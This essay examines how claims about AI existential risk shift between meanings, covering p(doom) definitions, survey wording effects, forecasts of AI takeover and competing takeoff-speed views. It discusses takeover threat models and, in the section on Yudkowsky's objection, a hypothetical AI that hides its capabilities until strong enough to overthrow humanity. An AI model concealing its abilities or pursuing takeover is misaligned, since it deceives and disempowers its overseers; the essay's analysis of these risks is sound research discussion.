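Some people believe the strong reading. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its publicity makes the same claim about any superintelligence built with methods remotely like today's. That condition was there from the start, as it was in Yudkowsky's op-ed in *Time*, so Yudkowsky and Soares are not retreating to a weaker claim when they point to it.

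Soares also signed the 2025 statement, although Mowshowitz reports that Soares would have written a different one. Signing it is consistent with the book's prediction, because anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has a reason to support a prohibition on building it, even alongside people who only fear for their jobs. Soares would be shifting only if he presented the broad support for the prohibition as support for the book's prediction.

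An open claim can still turn into a shift later. *Levels of Doom*, a forum post, argues that many of Yudkowsky's arguments would still hold if AIs cared about humans just enough to keep some of them alive. Humanity would then probably lose control of its future without dying out. If Yudkowsky accepted this, he could withdraw the claim about extinction and defend the one about control. If he instead defended only the claim about control but kept telling new audiences that everyone will die, he would meet all four conditions for a shift.

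### Two exchanges on forums

*AI Doomerism in 1879* (Gross, 2025) draws attention to a chapter by the novelist George Eliot. The chapter's narrator fears that machines will learn to repair and reproduce themselves and eventually supersede humanity. The narrator's friend replies that machines will always depend on us.

A sceptical commenter argued that if Eliot could anticipate today's fears about AI, those fears can't really rest on technical knowledge of modern AI. Others replied that "something smarter than us might displace us" is a simple idea that people could take seriously long before the technology existed. The sceptic then called this a motte and bailey, because it takes little evidence to show that AI doom is *possible*, but many people say that it is *probable*.

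The distinction is a good one, but the exchange under *AI Doomerism in 1879* doesn't show that anyone exploited it. The sceptic's main opponent thought that simple arguments could justify a probability of doom above 5 per cent, but did not personally put it above 50 per cent. When the opponent asked which people the sceptic was criticizing, the sceptic pointed to the announcement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The charge therefore fails the first condition, because the modest claim came from a commenter who was not claiming that doom is probable, and the bold one from Yudkowsky and Soares, who state it openly.

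The exchange also shows how someone can use both old arguments and new evidence without changing their claim. One commenter separated the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as broadly capable as a person, arrives soon from the probability of doom if it does. Suppose someone puts the second probability at 80 per cent on purely philosophical grounds. If progress in AI raises their estimate of the first from 10 to 70 per cent, their probability of doom from AGI arriving soon rises from 8 to 56 per cent, although the philosophical argument has not changed. The sceptic answered that AGI was always going to arrive eventually, so an earlier date is not in itself a reason to expect doom. That is right about whether doom will ever happen, unless an early arrival is more dangerous, for example because people have had less time to prepare.

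The other exchange was about how to persuade people to work on AI. One participant suggested starting with the very general argument that AI will probably transform the world, so influencing it is one of our best chances to improve the long-term future. Another responded with an imaginary conversation in which Alice, a safety researcher, tells Bob that AGI will have a huge impact. Bob agrees, because he is worried about racial discrimination and military AI. He asks what he can do, and Alice tells him to work on training AI from human feedback so that it doesn't pursue goals we didn't intend. Bob then starts working on that.

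Bob's reasons would have led him somewhere else, perhaps to campaigning against military AI. Within a single conversation, Alice has treated his agreement that AI matters as agreement about which problem matters. She may be sincere. If Bob challenged her and she replied only that AI will obviously be important, she would also meet the fourth condition. The person who had recommended the general argument agreed that someone convinced by one specific problem should work on it, but still thought a general argument was a good way to start, provided that people then think carefully about what could go wrong.

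The general argument is also incomplete. Garfinkel accepts that AI will probably change the world enormously, but doubts that this alone is a reason to work on it. An Englishman in 1780 could have known that industry would be important but had no way to make industrialization go better in the long run. To recruit Bob honestly, Alice would need to argue that unintended goals are a serious danger and that work on human feedback would reduce it.

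### Misusing the accusation

It is easy to mistake a disagreement within a group for a motte and bailey by taking the strong claim from one person and the weak claim from another. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Mowshowitz, who declined to sign it, complains that critics have used it ever since against anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if they all wanted that pause. A critic who assumes this will mistake any more modest proposal for a retreat, even when it comes from someone who never supported the pause.

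People make the same mistake about probabilities. A commenter on Adamczewski's summary had the impression that outsiders assume people who work on existential risks think catastrophe is likely, when most of those people think it is unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention anyway. If one of them says "I never claimed it was likely", that may sound like a retreat, but they may always have thought catastrophe was unlikely.

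Readers can also easily mistake a clarification for a retreat. The sceptic in the 1879 exchange first said that arguments for doom can't be based on technical details "in any deep or meaningful way". Later the sceptic explained that technical arguments were relevant but probably did not determine whether most believers thought doom was likely. I think this was a narrower restatement, because the sceptic presented it as their actual position and kept to it, though a hostile reader could call it a motte and bailey too. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have likewise had to explain what they mean by calling AI a "normal technology".

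A reader can judge a clarification by checking whether it fits the original words and what the speaker says afterwards. If it fits badly, the speaker should admit to having overstated the claim. But a critic who treats every qualification as a retreat and every refusal to qualify as extremism leaves the speaker no acceptable answer. It is often quicker to ask the speaker directly, "Do you think this is more likely than not?" In the 1879 exchange, people argued at length before the sceptic explained that "belief in AI doom" meant a probability above one half.

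## Stating which outcome and which probability "existential risk" refers to

Two people who think doom is more likely than not may still disagree about what will happen. One may expect everyone to die, while the other expects people to live on under AI systems they can't control. On some definitions both outcomes are existential catastrophes, and on others only the first is.

### Broad and narrow definitions

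Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom's 2013 definition, which covers anything that threatens the early extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition covers human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The difference matters because an AI might itself count as intelligent life from Earth. If AIs killed all humans and then built a civilization as good as any that humans could have built, that would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, but perhaps not under Bostrom's.

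Both definitions depend on the word "potential", and Carlsmith discusses two ways to measure it. The simpler one is to take the value of the best future still open to us. By that measure, a permanent dictatorship might not count as a catastrophe, because it could still choose to create a wonderful future. The other way takes into account how hard each future is to reach. Carlsmith adds that someone who expects misaligned AIs to run the world fairly well could deny that losing power to them would be an existential catastrophe.

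Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" primarily for extinction, because most of the AI debate is about extinction. Besides Bengio and Gomez, their examples of loose terminology include Joy Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI*, which criticizes the focus on existential risk while moving between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence. Another example is an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who take the risk seriously but use "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying how they differ.

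The narrow definition is clearer, but it excludes the conclusion of some well-known arguments. Carlsmith's, for example, ends with humanity's permanent loss of power, which doesn't require anyone to die. Swoboda and colleagues describe Carlsmith's scenarios as leading to extinction, which goes beyond his conclusion.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why a prediction of human extinction needs more support than a prediction of global disaster. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave some alive. Anyone who predicts extinction has to show why intervention and adaptation would fail everywhere and leave no survivors. People could also become permanently disempowered without a disaster, by handing more and more authority to AI until they were unable to take it back.

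### Gradual and partial losses

Kasirzadeh's own distinction is between two ways a catastrophe could come about. On the *decisive* hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller harms such as misinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs weaken society over time, until a shock it could once have survived makes it collapse permanently. Ord reserves "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, so a slow decline may not qualify.

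Geoffrey Hinton has said that his worries about existential risk "are different" from the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the harms Gebru studies could be the early stages of an existential catastrophe. Someone who documents AI misinformation has shown that one of these harms exists, but would still have to show that such harms build on each other and that society could not recover.

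"Loss of control" has a similar range of meanings. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides it into three grades:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but too little to count as a national-level event. An AI agent that deletes a company's files against instructions would be an example.
- **Bounded loss of control** is more serious, but is not both permanent and global.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects every nation.

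The *Playbook* found that existing writing on loss of control doesn't make clear whether the term means deviation or strict loss of control. It reasonably suggests that some deviations may be early warnings of worse to come. But a long list of deleted files is evidence for strict loss of control only if there is some reason to think such incidents would grow.

### What "p(doom)" measures

People often ask each other for their "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this in its main text as the risk of human extinction from losing control of a superintelligence. A footnote defines it as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes" from AI, which also covers outcomes other than extinction and causes other than loss of control. The same work lists Hinton's p(doom) as 50 per cent. Yet in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers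 reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Hinton calls 10 per cent a "not unreasonable estimate" for human extinction. Hinton may have become less worried, or the 50 per cent may have included outcomes other than extinction.

One critic argues that "doom" covers at least seven outcomes. In the mildest, people survive but machines do everything better than they do, including being friends. In another, the population dwindles as machines replace workers and soldiers. In a third, an AI species that resembles us wipes us out and lives on. Some of the seven are worse than death. The critic calls p(doom) a seven-way motte and bailey, possibly a subconscious one, because people who give similar probabilities seem to agree about the future when they don't.

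The critic illustrates the differences with two buttons. The first has a 15 per cent chance of killing about 95 per cent of people and permanently ending industrial civilization. The second has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and leaving the universe to an AI species, whose future would be worth 70 per cent of ours. Only the second button risks "doom" if the word means immediate extinction. If it means a permanent and drastic loss of potential, the first button carries a 15 per cent risk and the second arguably carries none. The critic prefers the second button. Many people would not, but the definition of "doom" still determines which button is riskier.

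The critic also objects to how people use the number in arguments. Some ask an opponent for a p(doom), laugh if it is tiny, and otherwise ask how anyone could gamble with everyone's lives without supporting a ban. The critic compares this to asking someone in 1900 for the probability of doom from the greenhouse effect and being told 20 per cent. The questioner demands a ban on major machinery that emits carbon dioxide, then a ban on owning such machines at home, then state control of all of them. Anyone who refuses all three seems to be recklessly risking the world.

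Refusing to ban engines would have been reasonable. Serious warming was generations away and a ban would have been enormously expensive, so the threshold calculation given earlier could easily have favoured refusal. But this defence depends on specifying what "doom" would have involved and when. Someone who thought there was a 20 per cent chance of everyone dying within ten years would need a much better reason to refuse a ban.

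Defenders of p(doom) say it is a quick, useful way to find out whether someone takes existential risk seriously. That is fair when people's estimates are far apart. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it near zero. A difference in definition is unlikely to explain that gap.

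The shorthand works less well in the middle of the range. One forum writer gives a 2.6 per cent chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone, and about 8 per cent that people will use AI to bring about extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Some people call anyone above 10 per cent a "doomer". This writer is well below that line if only misaligned AI counts, and just above it if misuse counts too.

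### How the wording of a survey changes the answers

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Each respondent answered at most one of three versions of a question. The first was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the first.

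In a separate question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point and divide 100 per cent probability among its possible long-run effects on humanity. One option was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
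| Inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so its probability can't be higher. Yet respondents gave it a higher median and mean probability. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the means are about 2.7 standard errors apart, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the two groups were similar. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

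The question about "extremely bad" effects covers the widest range of harms but has the lowest mean, perhaps because respondents had to divide 100 per cent among good and bad outcomes. The choice of average also matters. For the original wording, one newspaper could use the median and report that the typical researcher puts the probability at 5 per cent, while another could use the mean and report that researchers put it at 16 per cent on average. The mean is higher because a minority gave high estimates.

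Grace and colleagues cite a related study that found a far larger wording effect. College graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was worded, and were much lower when it included the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are more used to numbers. Only 15 per cent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

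Newer surveys have similar problems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question about AI advances for an audience at Harvard, adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 per cent. The added word may have encouraged people to imagine that nobody slows AI down. But the audience members had also chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers did. We can't tell from the survey how much each of these affected the mean.

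*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gave AI models the original question word for word, so the "existential risk" in its title is the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, with no deadline.

Even "permanent disempowerment" has more than one reading. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent, but both figures include respondents who understood disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10 per cent but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment, which in their view might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even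 if no present-day humans were around.

A percentage reported as a probability sometimes measures something else. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute's report first presented as a probability. But an expert who was certain that progress would be slow would still have answered 23 per cent if they expected that share of the panel to call it rapid. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute changed the presentation after critics objected.

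Survey statements that respondents can only agree or disagree with are even vaguer. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43 per cent agreed that such risks "are generally overstated", and 42 per cent that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone rated both statements about catastrophic risks, at least 20 per cent agreed with both. Someone could consistently do so. For example, a person who puts the probability at 3 per cent might want researchers to be concerned and also think that those who say 50 per cent are exaggerating.

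One of Field's tables also shortens the statement to say that researchers should "consider" catastrophic risks, which is weaker than saying they should be concerned about them. The sample was small, and only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied.

### One person, several probabilities

Suppose that a forecaster, Nadia, divides the future into six non-overlapping outcomes and estimates the probability of each by two dates. She dates each outcome to when people pass the point of no return or, for a temporary takeover, to when the takeover begins. A takeover in 2029 that kills the last human in 2040 therefore belongs in the first column.

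| Outcome | By the end of 2029 | By the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and everyone dies | 1% | 6% |
| AI takes over, and people survive but never regain power | 4% | 16% |
| AI takes over, but people later regain power | 1% | 3% |
| People lose power for good without an AI takeover | 1% | 10% |
| Everyone dies because of AI, but without a takeover | 0% | 2% |
| None of these | 93% | 63% |

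If a dictator used AI to rule forever, everyone else would lose power without an AI takeover. Someone could also use AI to engineer a pandemic that kills everyone, which wouldn't be an AI takeover either.

Nadia's probability of extinction by 2100 is 6 + 2 = 8 per cent. Her probability of an AI takeover is 6 + 16 + 3 = 25 per cent, and her probability that people survive but lose power for good is 16 + 10 = 26 per cent. For the period to the end of 2029, the three figures are 1, 6 and 5 per cent. The three probabilities shouldn't be added together, because a takeover that people survive without regaining power counts towards both the second and the third.

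If existential catastrophe means extinction or lasting disempowerment, she puts its probability at 34 per cent by 2100. So when a journalist asks for her p(doom), she could honestly answer 1 per cent or 34 per cent. She would be shifting between readings if she told the journalist 34 per cent, let readers assume she meant everyone dying, and then defended the number by citing futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

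### Christiano's warning about the next three years

Paul Christiano has given separate probabilities for different outcomes for years, and headlines have often merged them. In 2023, TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* led with a 50 per cent chance of doom, although in the same interview Christiano had put an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent. He then published a breakdown, partly because people had misread such numbers. It gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, and a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within those ten years. Takeover accounted for only 11 of those 20 points.

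In November 2026 Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano then explained, as quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), that in a takeover AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and an ordinary person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. Christiano found it hard to say what "high" meant, but called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

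In Nadia's terms, this is a claim about takeover by the end of 2029, including takeovers that people survive. Christiano discussed deaths separately, saying it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die during or soon after a takeover. That is not a probability of extinction or a claim that most people will die.

The subtitle of Wells's article makes the much stronger claim that, according to a top AI researcher, "AI will probably kill most of us". Even if every takeover killed most people, the coin flip would make that only about 50 per cent likely, and only if nobody slowed development. If half of takeovers killed most people, as in Christiano's 2023 figures, the probability would be about 25 per cent. Christiano came closer to the subtitle when he said in the lecture that an AI accident was the most likely reason for most people in the room to die. But the most likely of many causes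 can still have a probability below one half.

Semafor had made a similar jump in September. Its headline was about a warning of human extinction, but the article quoted Christiano on an "irreversible loss of control" and the possibility that most people would die.

A week after the first lecture, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This figure is compatible with the coin flip, though the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, may have made it look like a retreat. The 10 per cent covers one year and allows for the possibility that developers slow down, while the coin flip covers three years and assumes that they don't. A steady 10 per cent a year would come to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, over three years, and Christiano expects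 much of the risk to come after the first year. He also told Patel there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, but that is a claim about AI's capabilities, not about harm.

The coin flip and the 22 per cent from 2023 rest on different conditions, so they don't show that Christiano's estimate has more than doubled. The 22 per cent allowed for efforts to prevent a takeover. When someone asked in 2023 what would happen without any such efforts, Christiano said about 50 per cent. That condition is closer to the coin flip's, though "no effort" and "as fast as possible" aren't the same. The clearest change is that in 2023 the ten years began whenever someone built powerful AI, whereas the three years began in November 2026.

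### A template for a complete claim

A claim about the risk from AI is complete when it states an outcome, a cause, a date, a probability and any conditions:

*If [conditions], there is a [probability] chance that [cause] will lead to [outcome] by [date].*

Christiano's coin flip fits the template as follows.

| Part | What it should state | Christiano's coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What happens, to how many people, and whether they can undo it | AI systems are in charge and people can't stop them; the number of deaths is left open |
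| Cause | AI pursuing its own goals, misuse by people, war, gradual dependence or something else | AI systems pursuing goals |
| Date | A calendar date, and what must have happened by then | Takeover by November 2029 |
| Probability | A number or range, and whose estimate it is | About 50 per cent, in Christiano's judgement |
| Conditions | What the estimate assumes people will do | Development continues as fast as possible |

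The template leaves out the word "risk", which Kasirzadeh notes can mean an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by the size of the loss.

Giving a range is often more honest than giving a single number. Christiano said in 2023 that the figures in the breakdown had "0.5 significant figures", and that he might answer the same question with 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another. Writers who cite a survey result should also state whether it is a mean or a median, and quote the question.

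The assumptions behind an estimate of existential risk matter most when someone uses it to argue for a policy. The benefit of slowing AI development depends on how likely a catastrophe is if nobody slows it, so an estimate that assumes no slowing is more relevant to that decision than one that assumes some. A forecast of what will happen should include the chance that governments or companies act.

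Speakers can leave an outcome or a probability unspecified if they say so. In the lecture, Christiano gave a probability for takeover but not for extinction, so a journalist who wants a figure for extinction should ask him for one.

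## Separating speed, suddenness and concentration in claims about takeoff

Anyone who expects an AI takeover by the end of 2029 also has to expect AI to become far more capable in about three years. People usually discuss that change as a "fast" or "slow" takeoff, but they have used these words to answer at least four questions:

- How much time passes between human-level AI and superintelligence?
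- Does progress break sharply with its earlier trend?
- How suddenly does the world economy speed up?
- Does one project get far ahead of everyone else?

### Four things "fast" can mean

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines takeoff speed by elapsed time. A takeoff is fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. As the research group AI Impacts points out, the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous, and the choice of start and end points can change the answer a lot. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the researcher Tom Davidson estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that AI would go from being able to do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive work to all of it in less than a year. For going from 20 to 100 per cent of AI research alone, Davidson's estimate was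 about 10 per cent.

Other writers mean a break in trend. Progress is continuous if it stays close to what people would have predicted from past progress, and discontinuous if it suddenly jumps ahead of that. A continuous takeoff can still be alarming. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart are at about the same height but the slope is too steep to ski down safely.

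Whether there is a break also depends on what one measures. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its rate of improvement stays the same, but the year it goes from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a third-tier journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society.

The other two meanings come partly from the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to surpass the rest of the world very quickly. Hanson expected many projects to advance together, which people came to call the slow view. But Hanson also thought AI could make the world economy double every few months, so they disagreed mainly about concentration.

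The table below gives four of the well-known positions in the wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, including one of several scenarios that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has considered. An "intelligence explosion" is a runaway process in which AI keeps making better AI.

| Position | Does the world change greatly beforehand? | Is there an intelligence explosion? | Is there a sudden jump? | Does one project get far ahead? |
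|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson | Yes | Probably not | No | No |

Christiano's "slow" takeoff includes an intelligence explosion, just as Yudkowsky's "fast" one does. Kokotajlo's scenario has a single leader but no sudden jump. This could happen if a project with a small lead used its AI to widen that lead step by step. A sudden jump could also happen without a single leader if every company adopted the same breakthrough in the same month.

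Elapsed time can also vary separately from the rest. One forum commenter imagined that training a superintelligence takes 10<sup>34</sup> computer operations and that training the first AI able to transform the world takes about a third as many. If developers triple their computing power each year, the two arrive about a year apart. In this scenario, progress is perfectly smooth and the takeoff is short, but the takeoff might still be decades away.

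### Christiano's test

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

The test is easiest to understand with numbers. Both of these invented economies start with an output of 100.

| Year | Growth in economy A | Output of A | Growth in economy B | Output of B |
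|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 19% | 137 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 30% | 179 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 50% | 268 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 100% | 536 | 100% | 232 |

Economy A more than doubles over years 2 to 5, from 105 to 268, before it first doubles within a single year, in year 6. Its takeoff is therefore slow, even though output grows more than fivefold in six years. Economy B grows by less than 13 per cent over any four years before its one-year doubling, so its takeoff is fast. At the end of year 6, Economy A is more than twice as large as Economy B.

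Growth can be extraordinary by historical standards without counting as either kind of takeoff. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario in which growth rises to 18 per cent a year and stays there from 2045. Output would then grow by 94 per cent every four years, just short of doubling, and would never double in one year.

AI can also improve gradually and still fail the test for a slow takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI might remain a tiny part of the economy until shortly before it transforms everything. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output is 100 and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400.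 Over the previous four years, AI output grew from about 1 to 100, so the total nearly doubled, from about 101 to 200. A little growth in human output would complete that earlier doubling, so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

If AI output quadruples every year instead, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 50 to 200, taking the total from 150 to 300. Over the previous four years, the total rose only from about 100 to 150, so the takeoff is fast. A modest difference in one growth rate changes the label, although people living through the two takeoffs might find them very similar.

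This matters for interpreting Christiano's own forecast. In the reply, Christiano raised the probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, but added that almost all of this probability was in worlds close to the boundary, and that more abrupt scenarios had become less likely. The change was therefore a smaller move towards Yudkowsky's view than it could look from the percentages alone.

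### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks the test misses his view. He expects the economy to keep growing at 5 per cent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes this line and lists it among its growth scenarios, at an annual rate of −99.9 per cent. The test can give two answers for this scenario, neither of which has much to do with what Yudkowsky is predicting. If output collapses and never recovers, there is no one-year doubling, so the takeoff is neither fast nor slow. If one counts whatever the AIs build after everyone is dead, the takeoff is fast.

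*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives two reasons why economic output might barely change before an AI catastrophe, even if AI itself improves smoothly. The first is regulation. Governments may keep self-driving cars off the road for years after AI can drive them, and until then the cars add nothing to output, but an AI doesn't need government permission to destroy the world. The second is deception. Suppose an AI with an IQ of 200 wants to overthrow humanity, needs an IQ of 800 to do it, and doubles its IQ every six months. Its best plan is to pretend to be less capable than it is for a year, during which it will contribute less to the economy than it could.

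Christiano responds to the general argument that a cruder version of a powerful technology usually comes first and has almost as much impact. Christiano therefore thinks weaker AI will have transformed the world before anyone builds a very powerful system, and that the dispute is mostly about this earlier period. The four-year doubling test addresses that dispute, because Christiano expects output to rise dramatically before then and Yudkowsky doesn't. But it is a poor warning sign, because anyone who waits for a four-year doubling before taking AI seriously has assumed that Christiano is right.

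The definition can also change a single person's forecast. One participant in these debates put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70 per cent in the intuitive sense and about 85 per cent by Christiano's test.

### When "slow" comes sooner

*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a 2024 forum post, argues that a "slow" takeoff could reach superintelligence sooner than a "fast" one, and prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". In a smooth takeoff, developers use each generation of AI to help build the next, so progress speeds up early. In a sharp one, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. Outside these debates, most people who hear "slow takeoff" will think powerful AI is a long way off, and the post warns that the label will mislead policymakers.

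Christiano has made a related claim, that in a slow takeoff AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky objects that "sooner" means sooner relative to superintelligence. For example, the fast view might predict no major effects before superintelligence arrives in 2030, while the slow view predicts major effects in 2032 and superintelligence in 2036. On the slow view, the effects would come four years before superintelligence, but by calendar date they would come two years later than on the fast view.

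Commenters on the 2024 post pointed out further confusions. One noted that "slow" means more than ten years to some people and more than six months to others. Another remembered people dismissing Yudkowsky's scenario as science fiction and recommending Christiano's "slow" one as more sensible, without realizing that it resembled the industrial revolution at a hundred times the speed. If the industrial revolution took 150 years, Christiano's scenario would take a year and a half, though someone else thought he had five to ten years in mind. Naming the unit, as in "a months-long takeoff", would be a simple improvement.

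### From rapid progress to no warning

Speed matters in this debate largely because of what people infer from it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sets out the usual inferences. If takeoff is slow, people will see what is happening, test AIs that are slightly below human level and get governments involved. If it is fast, there will be little warning, and safety measures will have to work the first time.

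An advocate shifts between readings by defending the claim that progress will be rapid and then concluding that nobody will see it coming. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), for example, claims that AI with human-level generality will probably lead "quickly" to superintelligence. Part of its evidence is that AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the best. This supports the claim that machines can pass human level within a year or so, at least in a game, but it doesn't show that they will do so overnight or in every field at once. One critic replied that going from basic competence to vast superiority has taken years in most fields, and sometimes decades.

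Bensinger and colleagues think AI's progress is already visible enough to justify a rapid response from governments, so they don't infer that there will be no warning. Someone who used their argument to claim that superintelligence will arrive without notice would also need to claim that progress will be sudden, or that developers or the AI itself will conceal it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that AI could improve rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys it. The public might then get no warning even if the company's own researchers watched the improvement for months.

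Having warning is also different from having time to act. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, September 2026) reported that some of the field's leading figures did not think we were ready for a rapid intelligence explosion. These figures are themselves giving a warning, and their concern is that there may be too little time to act on it.

### From gradual progress to ample time

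Critics can make the opposite shift. They refute the idea that AI will leap to superintelligence overnight, which is often easy, and conclude that there will be ample time to respond. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people give about AI risk, records one version, in which physical and infrastructural limits prevent a fast takeover, so society will have time to observe the early signs of AGI, debate them and respond. Another version is that developers will build AI gradually and can add safeguards at every stage.

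Even if takeoff won't happen overnight, it could still happen in six months. And even if it takes ten years, the conclusion needs a further premise, that people can and will respond adequately in that time. Yudkowsky doubts this. When Christiano suggested that everyone would probably be "freaking out" before AI became extremely powerful, Yudkowsky pointed out that officials responded sluggishly to Covid, even though its course was also fairly predictable.

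*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* shows with a simple model why gradual progress isn't enough. Let *C*<sub>AI</sub> be the demands that AI's capabilities place on safeguards, and *C*<sub>control</sub> the strength of those safeguards, both measured on the same scale. The gap between them is

*G* = *C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>control</sub>.

The gap grows whenever *C*<sub>AI</sub> grows faster than *C*<sub>control</sub>, even without a sudden jump. For example, if the demands start at 10 and rise by 3 a year, while the safeguards start at 12 and rise by 2 a year, the safeguards are adequate for only two years. If the safeguards start at 40, they are adequate for 30 years. So the model doesn't establish that gradual progress will be dangerous either. A growing gap may stay harmless for a long time, and nobody has a single scale for measuring both quantities.

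The length of a takeoff and its continuity can therefore matter for different reasons. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* distinguishes the two. It presents the case for starting takeoff early if that makes it slower and more continuous, on the grounds that time during takeoff is more valuable than time beforehand. Continuity helps if people can learn from weaker systems how to handle stronger ones, but it helps little if the stronger ones arrive before they have learned this. The post notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, usually says only "slow takeoff".

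A slow takeoff can still be dangerous, as Christiano's recent warnings illustrate. Christiano, the best-known defender of slow takeoff, warned Patel that AI might take over within a year, after a rapid intelligence explosion. The slow view always included an intelligence explosion, so he has not reversed his position on whether there will be one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the picture remarkably close to the one Christiano might have given a decade earlier, except for the timing.

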